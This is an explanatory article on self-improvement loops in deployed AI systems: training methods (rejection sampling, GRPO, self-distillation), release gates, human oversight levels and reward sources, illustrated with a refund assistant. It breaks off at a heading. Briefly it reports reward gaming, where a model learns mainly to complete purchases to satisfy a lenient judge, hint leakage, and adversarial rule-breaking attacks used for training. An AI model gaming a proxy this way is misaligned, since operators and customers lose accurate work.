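# Self-improvement loops in deployed AI systems: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on a task's own outputs

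## What is a self-improvement loop in a deployed AI system?

A self-improvement loop is a cycle in which the operator of an AI system trains the system on its own outputs. The system does a task, a person or a program scores the results, the operator uses the scores to train the system's model, and the updated model goes back to the task. Recommendation feeds have worked this way for years, but most products built on large language models, such as chatbots and coding assistants, do not. Their developers train a model, release it and leave it unchanged until the next one is ready.

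### Why a released model stays fixed

The *weights* of a model are the numbers inside it that training changes. In nearly every language-model product, the weights stop changing at release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights. Anthropic has committed to not updating the weights behind an existing Claude model ID, and it gives an improved version a new ID. A business that built its software around one version therefore knows that the weights will stay the same.

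Developers already have the machinery to change a model's weights after release, Goedecke observes in *What's so hard about continuous learning?*, since they could keep running new user input through the pipeline that trained it. But someone has to supervise the training, backing out of failed directions and rescuing stuck runs, and two runs of the same recipe on similar data can produce models of different ability. Goedecke guesses that an unattended loop would end with a worse model than it began with. According to *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a further round of improvement also normally requires people who know the training methods, large computing clusters and a training pipeline. Safety is another concern, because a developer runs its safety tests on one particular set of weights. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned, in remarks reported by Transformer,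 that the results may no longer hold for a model that keeps learning.

In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) dispute that freezing a system at release is the sensible default. They call the habit "train-then-fix" and argue that it wastes information whenever a system still receives a usable score after release, as a coding assistant does each time a programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion. They make an exception for finished problems, since a program that has provably solved checkers has nothing left to learn. They also acknowledge that their argument depends on having a score that can be trusted. Much of the difficulty of building a loop is in obtaining such a score.

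### The five steps

One turn of the loop goes like this.

1. Do the task. The deployed model handles real requests, and each complete attempt, including any tools it uses on the way, is a *rollout*.
2. Record the output. The operator stores the rollout, the input that prompted it, and a note of which *checkpoint*, or saved version of the weights, produced it.
3. Score it. A person, a rule, a test or another model gives the rollout a *reward*, the number that training tries to raise.
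4. Update the weights. Training produces a new checkpoint from the scored rollouts.
5. Test and redeploy. The new checkpoint replaces the old one only if it passes a test, the *release gate*.

A model can be seen as a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible output a probability for a given input. The update in step four shifts those probabilities. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to reproduce chosen examples, such as its own best past outputs. *Reinforcement learning* makes outputs more probable if they received a high reward and less probable if they received a low one. Either method can change all the model's weights, or freeze them and train a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of added weights that takes little storage and is easy to swap.

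*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal definition in describing a customer-service loop at Keeta, the food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan. Here θ denotes the weights now in service, and θ′ denotes the candidate produced by training θ on data extracted from its own rollouts. The next version in service is θ′ if Gate(θ′, θ) = 1, and θ otherwise. The candidate must therefore pass a comparison with the version it would replace, and if it fails, that turn of the loop ends with no change.

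### Five hundred refunds a day

Suppose an online shop receives 500 refund requests a day. An assistant built on a language model reads each message, looks up the order and drafts a reply. A staff member then sends the draft, edits it or throws it away.

In step one, a customer writes on Monday that a blender arrived cracked. The assistant looks up the order, finds that it is nine days old, within the shop's 30-day limit, and drafts a reply offering $40 back. The clerk rewrites the last sentence and sends the reply. The log now contains the customer's message, the order lookup, the draft, the text the clerk sent, the refund rules in force that day and the checkpoint number.

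The shop scores a draft 1 if the clerk approves it unchanged, 0 if the clerk discards it, and something in between if the clerk edits it, depending on how much of the draft survives. A separate rule cuts the score to 0 if the draft promises more money than the policy allows. The clerk's approval is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the shop's actual goal of giving the right refund to the right customer. A tired clerk may approve a wrong draft, and the loop will then count it as a good one.

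By Sunday the shop has 3,500 scored drafts. It uses them to train a LoRA adapter by reinforcement learning, then tests the new checkpoint on 300 old requests that it kept out of training, each with a correct outcome decided by a supervisor. If the new checkpoint does at least as well as the old one, the shop uses it to answer customers on Monday. Otherwise, the shop keeps the old one and looks for what went wrong.

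Keeta's loop is the closest published example to this one. Its model handles refunds, missing items, late deliveries and cancellations in seven regions, and each version served for between one and two weeks. Jiang and colleagues put far more work into the middle of the loop than the shop does. An inspection process continuously looks for conversations that went wrong. The next stage identifies the cause of each failure, because a bad reply may come from a broken tool or an outdated instruction sheet, and training on such a case would teach the model to compensate for a fault elsewhere. The system trains only on failures caused by the model, cutting each one off at the first wrong decision and pairing it with a verified correction.

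The last of Keeta's five updates used only 280 of these corrected failures. If one draft in twenty at the imaginary shop were faulty, it would collect 175 failures a week, so two weeks would give it a batch of similar size, less whatever it had to discard. Low volume alone therefore need not rule out a loop at a small business. The main expense is finding the failures and working out what the right answers would have been.

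### Three things that are not this loop

Terms like "self-refine" and "self-reward" lump together projects with very different goals, as Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, which sorts 1,250 papers on self-improvement in AI.

A turn of the loop changes the model's weights, so keeping notes doesn't count as one, even though it makes many assistants appear to learn. Claude can recall facts about a user, but only by storing them in a separate database and consulting it as it would an attached file. The refund shop could do the same by adding a line to the assistant's instructions saying that one blender model has a known fault and should be refunded without a photo. Replies would improve within the hour, but the improvement would disappear if the line were deleted. A note may well be the better tool for that job.

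Retraining is part of a self-improvement loop only if the model learns from its own outputs, however often it happens. If the shop paid people to write 2,000 exemplary replies every spring and fine-tuned the model on them, the weights would change but there would be no loop. Training on the assistant's own scored drafts would create one. Keeta used both kinds of training in sequence. Its first version learned by imitating logged conversations of GPT-5.4, the OpenAI model it was meant to replace. That version could follow the procedures, but inspectors confirmed more failures in its work than in that of the same model before any customer-service training. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to errors that appear only when a model acts on its own, in situations created by its earlier choices. Imitating another system's transcripts gives the model little practice in those situations, while training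 on its own rollouts provides that practice directly.

AI systems that do AI research are different because they produce new algorithms or better training methods. In the survey's terms, the improvement compounds across systems, not within one. The refund assistant gets better at refunds but does not redesign the training procedure, the scoring rule or the release gate. This is the main distinction Chen and colleagues draw, between "bounded" self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed, external standard, and "open-ended" recursive self-improvement, which also changes the standard or the improvement process itself. The terms can be confusing because the Keeta team also calls its own system recursive self-improvement, though it classifies the system as bounded.

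*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* describes a recent result that doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. In a single conversation, a model with 27 billion weights diagnosed its own failures and edited the weights responsible for them, without a training run. Its accuracy rose by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had not seen. The model chose the change to its weights, but the change was not based on a stream of deployed work.

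### How much of the loop runs by itself

The survey classifies loops by how much human review they involve. In a *human-in-the-loop* system, a person reviews every change. In a *human-on-the-loop* system, the improvement signal arises automatically, but people audit the results and control deployment. In a *closed loop*, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements with no human review. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers describe human-on-the-loop systems.

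The term "self-improvement loop" covers many arrangements, because a person or a program has to make three separate choices: which outputs to train on, what counts as a good output, and whether to deploy the new checkpoint. The refund shop could automate any of these and leave the others to people. It might train on every draft but have a manager approve each release, or release checkpoints automatically based on a test score but have a supervisor pick the training examples by hand.

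At Keeta, an outside model from a leading developer finds the deployed model's failures and writes corrections, using business rules that people wrote. A candidate model must then match the deployed version on a combined score from a simulated test of 559 cases, hold up in a live comparison with GPT-5.4, and get a person's approval. The team describes the system as "self-improving in its weights and training experience, not autonomous". It keeps the judging outside the model because it believes a model diagnosing its own failures would reinforce its errors.

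Monolith, the recommendation system of TikTok's owner ByteDance, is much nearer the automatic end. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) write in *Monolith* that training "does not stop" when the model goes into service. Software makes training examples by pairing each user action, such as a click or a like, with a record of what the user saw. It copies the changed parts of the model to the live version at intervals of minutes, too often for anyone to approve each update. Cursor, which makes a code editor, falls somewhere in between. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company produces a new checkpoint of its coding model as often as every five hours and runs automated tests before each release.

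Even at ByteDance, people decided which user actions the model should learn to predict. Operators have reason to make the reward the last choice they hand over to the system, as they do. According to the survey, bounded improvement starts to become open-ended when a system can rewrite its own definition of "better".

### Where the idea comes from

Language processing had a version of the loop by 1995. Yarowsky's *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* describes a program that distinguished living plants from factories in 7,538 sentences containing the word "plant". It started by using two clue words, "life" and "manufacturing", to label about 2% of the sentences. From those it learned which other words tended to appear near each sense. It then labelled the rest, kept the labels it was confident about, and trained again on the enlarged set, repeating this until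 nothing changed. Across twelve ambiguous words it averaged 96.5% accuracy, compared with 96.1% for a method trained on hand-labelled text. Without an extra rule that a word usually keeps one meaning throughout a document, its accuracy was 95.5%.

The program's only score was its own confidence, which Yarowsky recognized as a risk. A sentence could lose its label if confidence in that label fell in a later round, which corrected most early mistakes. Some misleading clue words still became entrenched, so he randomly varied the confidence threshold to help remove them.

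Recommender systems took their score from outside the system. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes a program that shows one article on each visit to Yahoo's front page and scores 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. It learns nothing about the articles it did not show, so it must sometimes try one that looks second-best. On logs of more than 33 million events, the method got 12.5% more clicks than one that ignored who the reader was. The refund assistant also gets limited feedback, since the shop sees how a customer reacts only to the reply it sent.

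Extra computation is a third source of improvement, used in game-playing programs. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) describes a method called expert iteration and applies it to the board game Hex. A neural network plays against itself to produce positions. In each position, a slow search runs thousands of simulated games to look for a better move than the network would have chosen. A new network learns to imitate the search, then guides the next round of searching and makes it stronger. In one test, search guided by a trained network beat unguided search in 97% of games, whereas unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. Each round can improve the network only to the extent that the search outperforms it. The method also relies on the rules of Hex to determine the winner indisputably, and a refund desk has no equivalent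 rules for judging its results.

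## How are a system's own outputs turned into a better model?

Once a deployed model's outputs have scores, the operator needs a rule for turning the scores into changes to the weights. The simplest rule is to discard the low-scoring outputs and train on the rest. Most later methods try to use some of the information this rule throws away.

### Keep the good outputs and imitate them

In *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, the model attempts each task, often several times. A *verifier*, which is any procedure that judges an output, removes the failures, and the operator fine-tunes the model on the remaining outputs. The improved model then attempts the tasks again.

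*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trained GPT-J, an early open model with 6 billion weights, on its own reasoning. The model wrote out its reasoning on 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and the program kept only the reasoning that led to a correct answer. The researchers repeated this until accuracy stopped rising, at 72.5%. That was 12.5 points higher than the same model scored when trained to give only answers, and about the same as a model 30 times its size.

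A question that the model never gets right contributes nothing to its training, so the loop eventually stalls. Zelikman and colleagues got around this by showing the model the correct answer, asking for reasoning that led to it, and then training on that reasoning as if the model had never seen the answer. But when Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Beyond Human Data*, they got many more solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning.

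ReST-EM samples many solutions to each problem and trains the model on the correct ones. Google's PaLM 2 models generated 32 solutions to each maths problem and 64 to each programming problem, and the program kept at most ten correct ones per problem so that easy problems would not fill the training set. Accuracy rose by about 6 points on both kinds of test. In maths, three rounds of sampling and training reached 41.9%, while a single round with three times as many solutions reached 40.3%. In programming, which had only 2,342 training problems, the second round made the model worse on new problems even as its score on the training problems kept rising. A deployed system is less prone to this failure because it gets new requests every day.

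Each round also has to start from some set of weights. *AdaSTaR* (2025) divides the successors of STaR into those that reset, always retraining the original base model, and those that accumulate, training the latest version further. Singh and colleagues found that both did about equally well on the programming problems they trained on, but resetting gave clearly better results on a different programming test. However, a reset model keeps only what it can relearn from its training data. If the refund shop reset its model every Sunday, that week's drafts, or an archive of older ones, would have to cover everything the model had learned so far.

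Rejection sampling also discards the faulty drafts, which hold most of the interesting information in the shop's log. It trains the model only on the remaining drafts, which are of a kind the model can already write.

### The policy gradient

For a model to learn from its failures as well, training has to make some outputs less probable. The operator can use the *policy gradient theorem* to work out whether to raise or lower each output's probability, and by how much.

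Take one request, x. The model can produce many different replies, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ produces the reply y. Each reply has a reward r(x, y). The average reward is then

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) · r(x, y)

where Σ_y means a sum over every possible reply. The operator wants ∇J(θ), the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the average reward fastest. Nobody can compute the sum directly, since there are far too many possible replies. The theorem gives a way around this:

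∇J(θ) = E_{y ~ π_θ} [ r(x, y) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ]

The term ∇ log π_θ(y | x) is the change to the weights that would make the reply y more probable. The reward multiplies this change, so a high reward makes y much more probable and a negative reward makes it less probable. E_{y ~ π_θ} is an average over the model's own replies, which the program estimates by sampling some replies, computing the reward-weighted change for each, and averaging the results.

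The slope of log π is 1/π times the slope of π, so ∇π = π · ∇ log π. Substituting this into the sum weights each reply's term by that reply's probability, so the sum is an average that can be estimated from sampled replies.

That step is also why the method needs *on-policy data*, outputs from the same version of the model that is being trained. The method uses samples in place of the probabilities π_θ, so each reply has to appear as often as the current model would produce it. An update changes those probabilities, so the replies in Monday's log are no longer in the right proportions.

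*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes training a deployed model on users' responses to its suggestions. Cursor's Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit. The company gives a positive reward for an accepted suggestion, a negative reward for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. After every training step, it has to release the new checkpoint to users to collect fresh data. One round of release and collection took 1.5 to 2 hours, and Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day.

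Rejection sampling is a special case of the policy gradient. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, failed outputs contribute nothing to the gradient, and Zelikman and colleagues point out that their filter therefore approximates the policy gradient. The update never directly lowers the probability of any output.

The plain version is noisy. Suppose the refund assistant's drafts usually score about 0.9. Training still pushes up the probability of a poor draft that scores 0.7, and it works only because it pushes better drafts up slightly more. The standard remedy is to subtract a *baseline*, the expected reward for that request, from the draft's reward. The result is the *advantage*, which for the poor draft is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. Subtracting a baseline removes much of the noise without changing the average direction of the update.

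Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used on its InstructGPT model in 2022, trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict the baseline. The critic is typically a full-sized language model itself, which doubles the memory needed, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of these methods by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026).

### Comparing attempts at the same task

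*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the critic. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and their average reward is the baseline. For attempt i, with reward r_i, the advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

where the mean and the standard deviation (std) are taken over the group.

Suppose the model attempts a task eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so a success gets more weight when successes are rarer.

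If all eight attempts fail, each score equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. It also learns nothing when all eight succeed. This is one reason for using large groups. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 attempts per question, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than older methods because the advantage depends entirely on how an attempt compares with the others in its group.

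GRPO became the default after DeepSeek used it to train its R1 reasoning model, but it is less clear why it works. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-weight maths model from Alibaba's open Qwen family with several methods separately and measured its average accuracy on three maths tests. The model scored 23.6% before this training, 56.3% after GRPO, 56.1% after an improved form of rejection sampling (which uses only the successes), and 53.9% after a plain policy gradient with rewards of +1 and −1.

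Xiong and colleagues attribute most of GRPO's lead over the plain policy gradient to an accidental filter on tasks where every attempt fails. With a reward of −1 for each failure, the plain policy gradient pushes the model away from all eight failed attempts without pushing it towards anything better, which did real damage. GRPO gives those attempts an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from them but avoids that damage. They also found that dividing by the standard deviation, another feature of GRPO, hardly mattered.

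Negative examples seem to help in the long run. Training on successes alone improved the model faster at first, but it quickly reduced the variety of the model's outputs, and GRPO overtook it. DeepSeekMath had also found that GRPO outperformed success-only training, on a smaller model. Still, a gap of 0.2 points is tiny, so an operator building a first loop would lose little by starting with rejection sampling, at least if the results on maths problems carry over to refunds.

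### One customer, one answer

GRPO requires the model to try the same task more than once from the same starting point. For a maths problem this takes only computing time, but the refund shop can't send one customer eight different replies. With a group of one, the mean reward equals the attempt's own reward, so the advantage is always zero.

The shop could build a simulated customer and generate the other seven attempts offline, but the reward would then come from the simulator instead of the customer. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) also argue in *CLaaS* that realistic copies of complex environments become prohibitively expensive to build.

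The policy gradient needs some baseline, but it doesn't have to come from a group of replies to the same prompt. PPO uses a critic instead. REINFORCE++ normalizes rewards across all the tasks in a batch, which is cruder, because an ordinary reply to an easy request will be rewarded as if it were unusually good. SPO keeps a running estimate of the usual reward for each prompt, according to Yang and colleagues. That suits a fixed set of training questions better than customer messages, which rarely repeat. Unlike most businesses, Cursor has enough traffic to average out a great deal of noise.

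A small operator therefore needs to learn more from each attempt. One number per conversation is very little information, especially as the methods above usually apply it equally to every *token*, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. If a 300-token reply fails because of one wrong word, the method penalises all 300 tokens equally. The shop often has much better information than a number, because the clerk may have said what was wrong.

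### Learning from written feedback

Suppose the assistant drafts a reply offering a cash refund, and the clerk rejects it with a note saying that the customer paid with a gift card, so the refund must be store credit. A language model can probably fix the reply after reading this note. *Self-distillation* trains the model to respond without the note as it would have responded with it.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), in which one model plays two roles. The *student* receives only the request x. The *teacher* is the same model with the feedback f added to its prompt.

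1. The student writes a reply, y.
2. The environment or a person returns feedback, such as an error message or the clerk's note.
3. The program runs the teacher over the reply that already exists and records how probable each token is now that the feedback is in view.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The teacher writes nothing new. It only rescores the student's text, which is much faster than generating a fresh reply. The advantage of the token y_t, the one at position t, is

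A_t = log [ π_θ(y_t | x, f, y_<t) / π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

where y_<t stands for the tokens before it. Say the word "cash" had a probability of 0.60 without the clerk's note and has 0.05 with it. Its advantage is log(0.05 / 0.60), about −2.5. The greeting at the top of the reply is as probable as before, so its advantage is near zero and training leaves it alone. The full method also covers words that the student could have written but didn't, so it can raise the probability of "credit" at the same position.

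SDPO minimizes the *KL divergence* between the student's and teacher's full distributions at each position. For two distributions p and q, this is KL(p‖q) = Σ p · log(p / q), which is zero when they are identical and grows as they become more different. The program holds the teacher fixed during each update because training could otherwise reduce the divergence by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

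Hübotter and colleagues tested this on 131 programming-contest questions with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. GRPO raised accuracy from 27.9% to 41.2%, while SDPO raised it to 48.8% and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. The model was scored on the same questions it trained on, though training used only half of each question's tests and the final score used all of them. On science and tool-use tasks with separate test questions, SDPO's lead was smaller, averaging 70.2% to GRPO's 66.6%, and GRPO did better in biology with both models tested.

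The experiment still sampled groups of attempts, and when one attempt in a group succeeded, the program showed that solution to the teacher as part of the feedback. Accuracy after 60 training steps was 48.3% with both the solution and the error messages, and 39.9% with error messages alone. A live system that sees one attempt per request is closer to the second case, where SDPO loses most of its advantage over GRPO. SDPO can still run without a group, and it can learn from a failure before any attempt has succeeded.

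The method also depends on the model being good at using feedback. SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size, and on a model with 1.5 billion weights it did worse than GRPO. The teacher's weights change along with the student's, and those changes have to be limited. When the teacher changed freely, training eventually diverged and accuracy never got past 36.1%, whereas tying the teacher to its starting point or to a slow-moving average gave about 50%. SDPO also trains the model to agree with the teacher rather than directly to earn reward, so if the model misreads the clerk's note, training will reinforce the misreading.

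The form of the feedback makes a large difference. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) gave the teacher a step-by-step critique that followed the student's own reasoning. This beat GRPO by 16.11 points and showing the teacher a reference solution by 5.27 points. The critique changed the probabilities mainly at the tokens where the reasoning failed. For the shop, this suggests that a clerk who marks the faulty sentence may be more useful than one who supplies a perfect reply. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the model instead writes a second answer after reading the feedback, and training teaches it to produce answers like that the first time.

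Users often don't write deliberate feedback, but their next message still contains some. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks for YES or NO, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains that they wanted only one word. Training on the complaint lowers the probability of the extra words, without a reward or a second attempt. They trained on 14,000 real, unlabelled conversations, after dropping about 6,000 in which the user never replied. The gains were modest. Qwen3-8B improved by 0.8 to 2.6 points on five tests of following instructions, writing, reasoning and knowledge. A smaller model gained 8.2 points on one of these tests but lost 1.2 on maths and coding.

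This kind of training can become unstable on longer tasks. AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026) reports a talk in which Ronak Malde, whose company Trajectory sells such training, described this happening to a model with 120 billion weights on tasks with 50 to 100 tool calls. The student's attempts strayed far from anything the teacher would do, each update pushed it to change course, and it ended up filling its work with "wait" and "but". Another problem was *hint leakage*, in which the student learns to repeat information that only the teacher was given. For example, if the teacher is given the hint that a user can't log in because a security token has expired, the student may learn to state this cause without investigating. To prevent this, Trajectory has a model rewrite the hint as "search the logs". Malde said that with such fixes the method beat reinforcement learning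 on long office tasks, but he gave no figures.

### From experience to notes to weights

SDPO applies feedback to the attempt that prompted it. A deployed model could also draw general lessons from many attempts, as Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) propose in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*. Their method alternates between two stages.

In the first stage, the model reads the records of its past attempts one by one, writes down rules or strategies that might help in future, and adds them to the end of a list. The second stage trains these lessons into the model's weights. The model being trained, called the student, responds without the list to situations from a separate set of recorded attempts. Training then moves the student's token probabilities towards those of a frozen copy of the model that has the list in its prompt. The updated model goes back to work and draws new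 lessons from its new attempts.

The operator does all the training using recorded text, and doesn't need a numerical reward or a replay of the user's situation.

Dong and colleagues tested it on two small puzzle games without telling the model the rules. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a three-by-three grid while avoiding two holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target. After each move, the game describes what happened. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved after the first round.

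| Game and model | Source of experience | In the prompt | In the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 4 billion weights (7.5% at the start) | Raw records of past games | 10.9 | 7.8 |
| | Lessons drawn from them | 18.2 | 21.4 |
| Frozen Lake, 1.7 billion weights (7.3% at the start) | Lessons from a larger model | 18.0 | 22.7 |
| | The model's own lessons | 23.8 | 31.1 |

Training on the raw records barely helped, and almost all the improvement came from the lessons. A model also learned more from its own lessons than from a larger model's, perhaps because the larger model's strategies were too advanced for it. Further rounds raised the scores again.

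These are toy games, and a 31% success rate on a nine-square grid is not impressive in itself. Although there is no reward, the game's text reliably shows whether the player reached the goal or fell into a hole. Feedback in deployment can be less clear, since a customer who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up.

### Correcting for stale data

All of these methods work best on fresh outputs, meaning those from the current version of the model, but a deployed loop rarely has perfectly fresh ones. By the time a customer has answered and a clerk has scored the draft, the model may have been trained further. DeepSeekMath compared rejection sampling from the original model with rejection sampling from the model as it trained. The two did equally well early on, when the models were still similar, but the fresh data did clearly better later.

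The usual correction is an *importance weight*, the probability of an output under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced it:

w = π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x)

Suppose that, for a certain kind of request, the old assistant refunded at once in 20% of drafts and asked for a photo in 80%, while the current one refunds at once in 40% and asks for a photo in 60%. Each old refund draft gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.2 = 2, and each old photo request gets 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. In a set of ten old drafts, the two refunds then count as four and the eight photo requests as six, which matches the proportions the current model would produce.

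The correction is right on average, but it can be wildly noisy. If the current model gives a reply a probability of 0.5 and the old one gave it 0.01, that single draft counts as fifty. PPO and GRPO therefore *clip* the weight, usually token by token. For an output with advantage A, they maximize

min( w · A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip keeps w between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, a good output gets no further encouragement once it is 20% more probable than when the old model wrote it. Clipping matters in practice. When Xiong and colleagues added importance weights to rejection sampling without clipping, the result was worse than using no correction at all. With both, average accuracy rose from 52.3% to 56.1%.

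To compute these weights, an operator needs the probability that the old model assigned to each token. Kleine Buening and colleagues didn't have these probabilities because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had generated the replies in their logs, so they had to use a biased version of their objective. The refund shop should record the probabilities with each draft, or at least keep every checkpoint so that it can compute them later.

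### The KL penalty

Clipping limits how far the model moves from the version that produced the data. Many recipes also add a *KL penalty*, which grows as the model diverges from a *reference* version, often the one from which training started. Training then maximizes the reward term minus β · KL(π_θ‖π_ref), where π_ref is the reference and β sets the strength of the penalty. The model can still move away from the reference, but only where the gain in reward exceeds the penalty.

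DeepSeekMath set β to 0.04 and estimated the divergence for each token as

π_ref / π_θ − log(π_ref / π_θ) − 1

If both versions give a token the same probability, this is 1 − 0 − 1 = 0. If the current model gives it 0.50 and the reference gave it 0.25, the result is about 0.19, and multiplying by β makes the penalty 0.008. If the reference gave it only 0.005 instead, the penalty is about 0.14. This is small next to an advantage of 1.73, but it applies at every token. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO puts it in the training objective, which keeps the advantage simple to calculate.

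Some recipes leave out the penalty. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) drops it for simplicity and to save the memory that the reference model's weights would take up. Others keep the penalty but update the reference. DeepSeekMath reset the reference to the current model at the start of each round, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes periodically replacing it with the latest version so that the model has room to explore. This choice has a large effect in a loop that runs for months, because a penalty measured against last week's release limits how far the model moves in a week but not how far it moves in a year.

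### Training while the server runs

The refund shop waits until Sunday to train its model. Malde's company also works in batches. It collects data from use, trains offline and uploads the result, and Malde says immediate learning is still far away. CLaaS, short for "continual learning as a service", is a prototype of a faster approach, in which one graphics processor runs the model for users while another trains it.

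Each finished conversation goes into a *replay buffer*, a store of recent rollouts, with its reward and a record of which model version produced it. Once the buffer holds enough examples, the trainer draws random batches from it to update a LoRA adapter, using importance weights and clipping to correct for rollouts from older versions. The program loads each new adapter into the server without stopping it. Rollouts leave the buffer when it is full or when they have been there for more than a set number of updates.

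Fallah and colleagues tested the system on Qwen3-8B with 100 scenarios, about a fifth of the refund shop's daily traffic. The model had to follow complicated rules. Another model, playing the user, sent messages meant to make it break them and adapted these attacks as the defence improved. Each scenario produced one rollout, which ruled out GRPO. They divided the scenarios into five groups, saved a checkpoint after each, and averaged the results of nine runs. The figures are percentages of successful defences, except for forgetting, which is the drop in percentage points on earlier groups.

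| Method | Groups not yet seen | Forgetting | All groups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | – | 27.2 |
| Past examples in the prompt | 28.3 | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 8.3 | 43.9 |
| PPO | 37.6 | 5.4 | 49.0 |
| SDPO | 61.2 | 4.2 | 75.2 |

The 75.2% overstates the improvement, because by the end the model had trained on all five groups. The 61.2% on groups it had not yet seen is a better measure, and it is still more than twice the starting figure. This result is also the best evidence here that self-distillation works with a single attempt per task, the setting where Hübotter and colleagues' own results leave some doubt. But it comes from one small model, one kind of task and an automatic verifier that had exact information about which rules applied.

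Reusing old rollouts was essential to learning from so few scenarios. With REINFORCE++, results improved as Fallah and colleagues raised the age limit for rollouts from 1 update to 25, but training collapsed at 50. With SDPO, it did not collapse at 50. The published algorithm has no release gate between the trainer and the live server, so an operator who copied it and set the limit too high would serve the collapsed model to customers.

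## Where does the reward come from?

The refund shop rewards its assistant for drafts the clerk approves, partly because a clerk already reads every draft. It could instead check each refund against its records, see whether the customer comes back, ask the customer for a rating, or have another model grade the draft. The signals that measure success most directly tend to be slow or available for only a few tasks.

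### Automatic checks

A program can run the model's code against tests, or compare its answer with a known correct one, and return a score within seconds or minutes. The score can also fall between pass and fail. In an example from OpenAI, a model answers questions about a company's security policy with a verdict and an explanation. An exact text comparison scores the verdict 0 or 1, another model scores the explanation between 0 and 1, and the reward is the average of the two. A correct verdict with an explanation scored 0.75 gets a reward of 0.875. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases*, a guide to a service the company is now winding down, recommends gradual scores like this because they give the model more to learn from. It also warns that multiple-choice tasks reward lucky guesses, and that a task is too vague to train on if two careful people often disagree about the answer.

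In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran the same loop with several different rewards, which makes them easier to compare. A model with 0.6 billion weights attempted 30 purchases a day in a simulated online shop. Each night, the program trained a LoRA adapter on the attempts a judge had accepted. One judge was the shop's own score, which compares the purchase with the request on type, attributes, options and price. With this judge, the model's result on 50 separate test tasks rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 in a week and stayed there.

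Checks err mainly by passing outputs that aren't good. Kongsilp's judge accepted any purchase that scored at least half marks, and the model learned mostly to complete purchases. The share of test tasks on which it bought something rose from 19% to 99%, while the average score of a purchase fell from 67 to 63. A check also misses anything it wasn't written to test. The refund shop's software can confirm that $40 reached the right card, but not that the reply was polite. For most requests, the shop also has no correct answer on file.

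### Business outcomes

The reward can also be 1 if the business got the outcome it wanted, such as a support ticket staying closed. Cappelli (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, describes a medical-supply company whose goal is *containment*, the share of calls that the model handles from start to finish. Some of the callers are in a panic and may need a person, but handing them over counts as a failure under this measure.

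Often the outcome is partly a guess. Intercom sells a customer-service agent called Fin. Its *Autonomous Resolution* distinguishes a "hard" resolution, in which the customer confirms that the problem is solved, from a "soft" one, in which the customer leaves without asking for more help, possibly because they have given up. Intercom cancels a resolution if the customer reopens the conversation, but it may not notice if the customer phones instead, a gap raised on its user forum in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026). Another Intercom customer, bosbeest, objects in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* that a conversation can count as resolved even when a staff member has stepped in after Fin's answer. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* points out that most vendors have their own AI decide whether it resolved a case, which is a conflict of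 interest if they charge per resolution.

Outcomes also take time to observe. If the refund shop waits 14 days to see whether a ticket stays closed, it will have trained two newer checkpoints before it can score a draft from Monday.

### What users do

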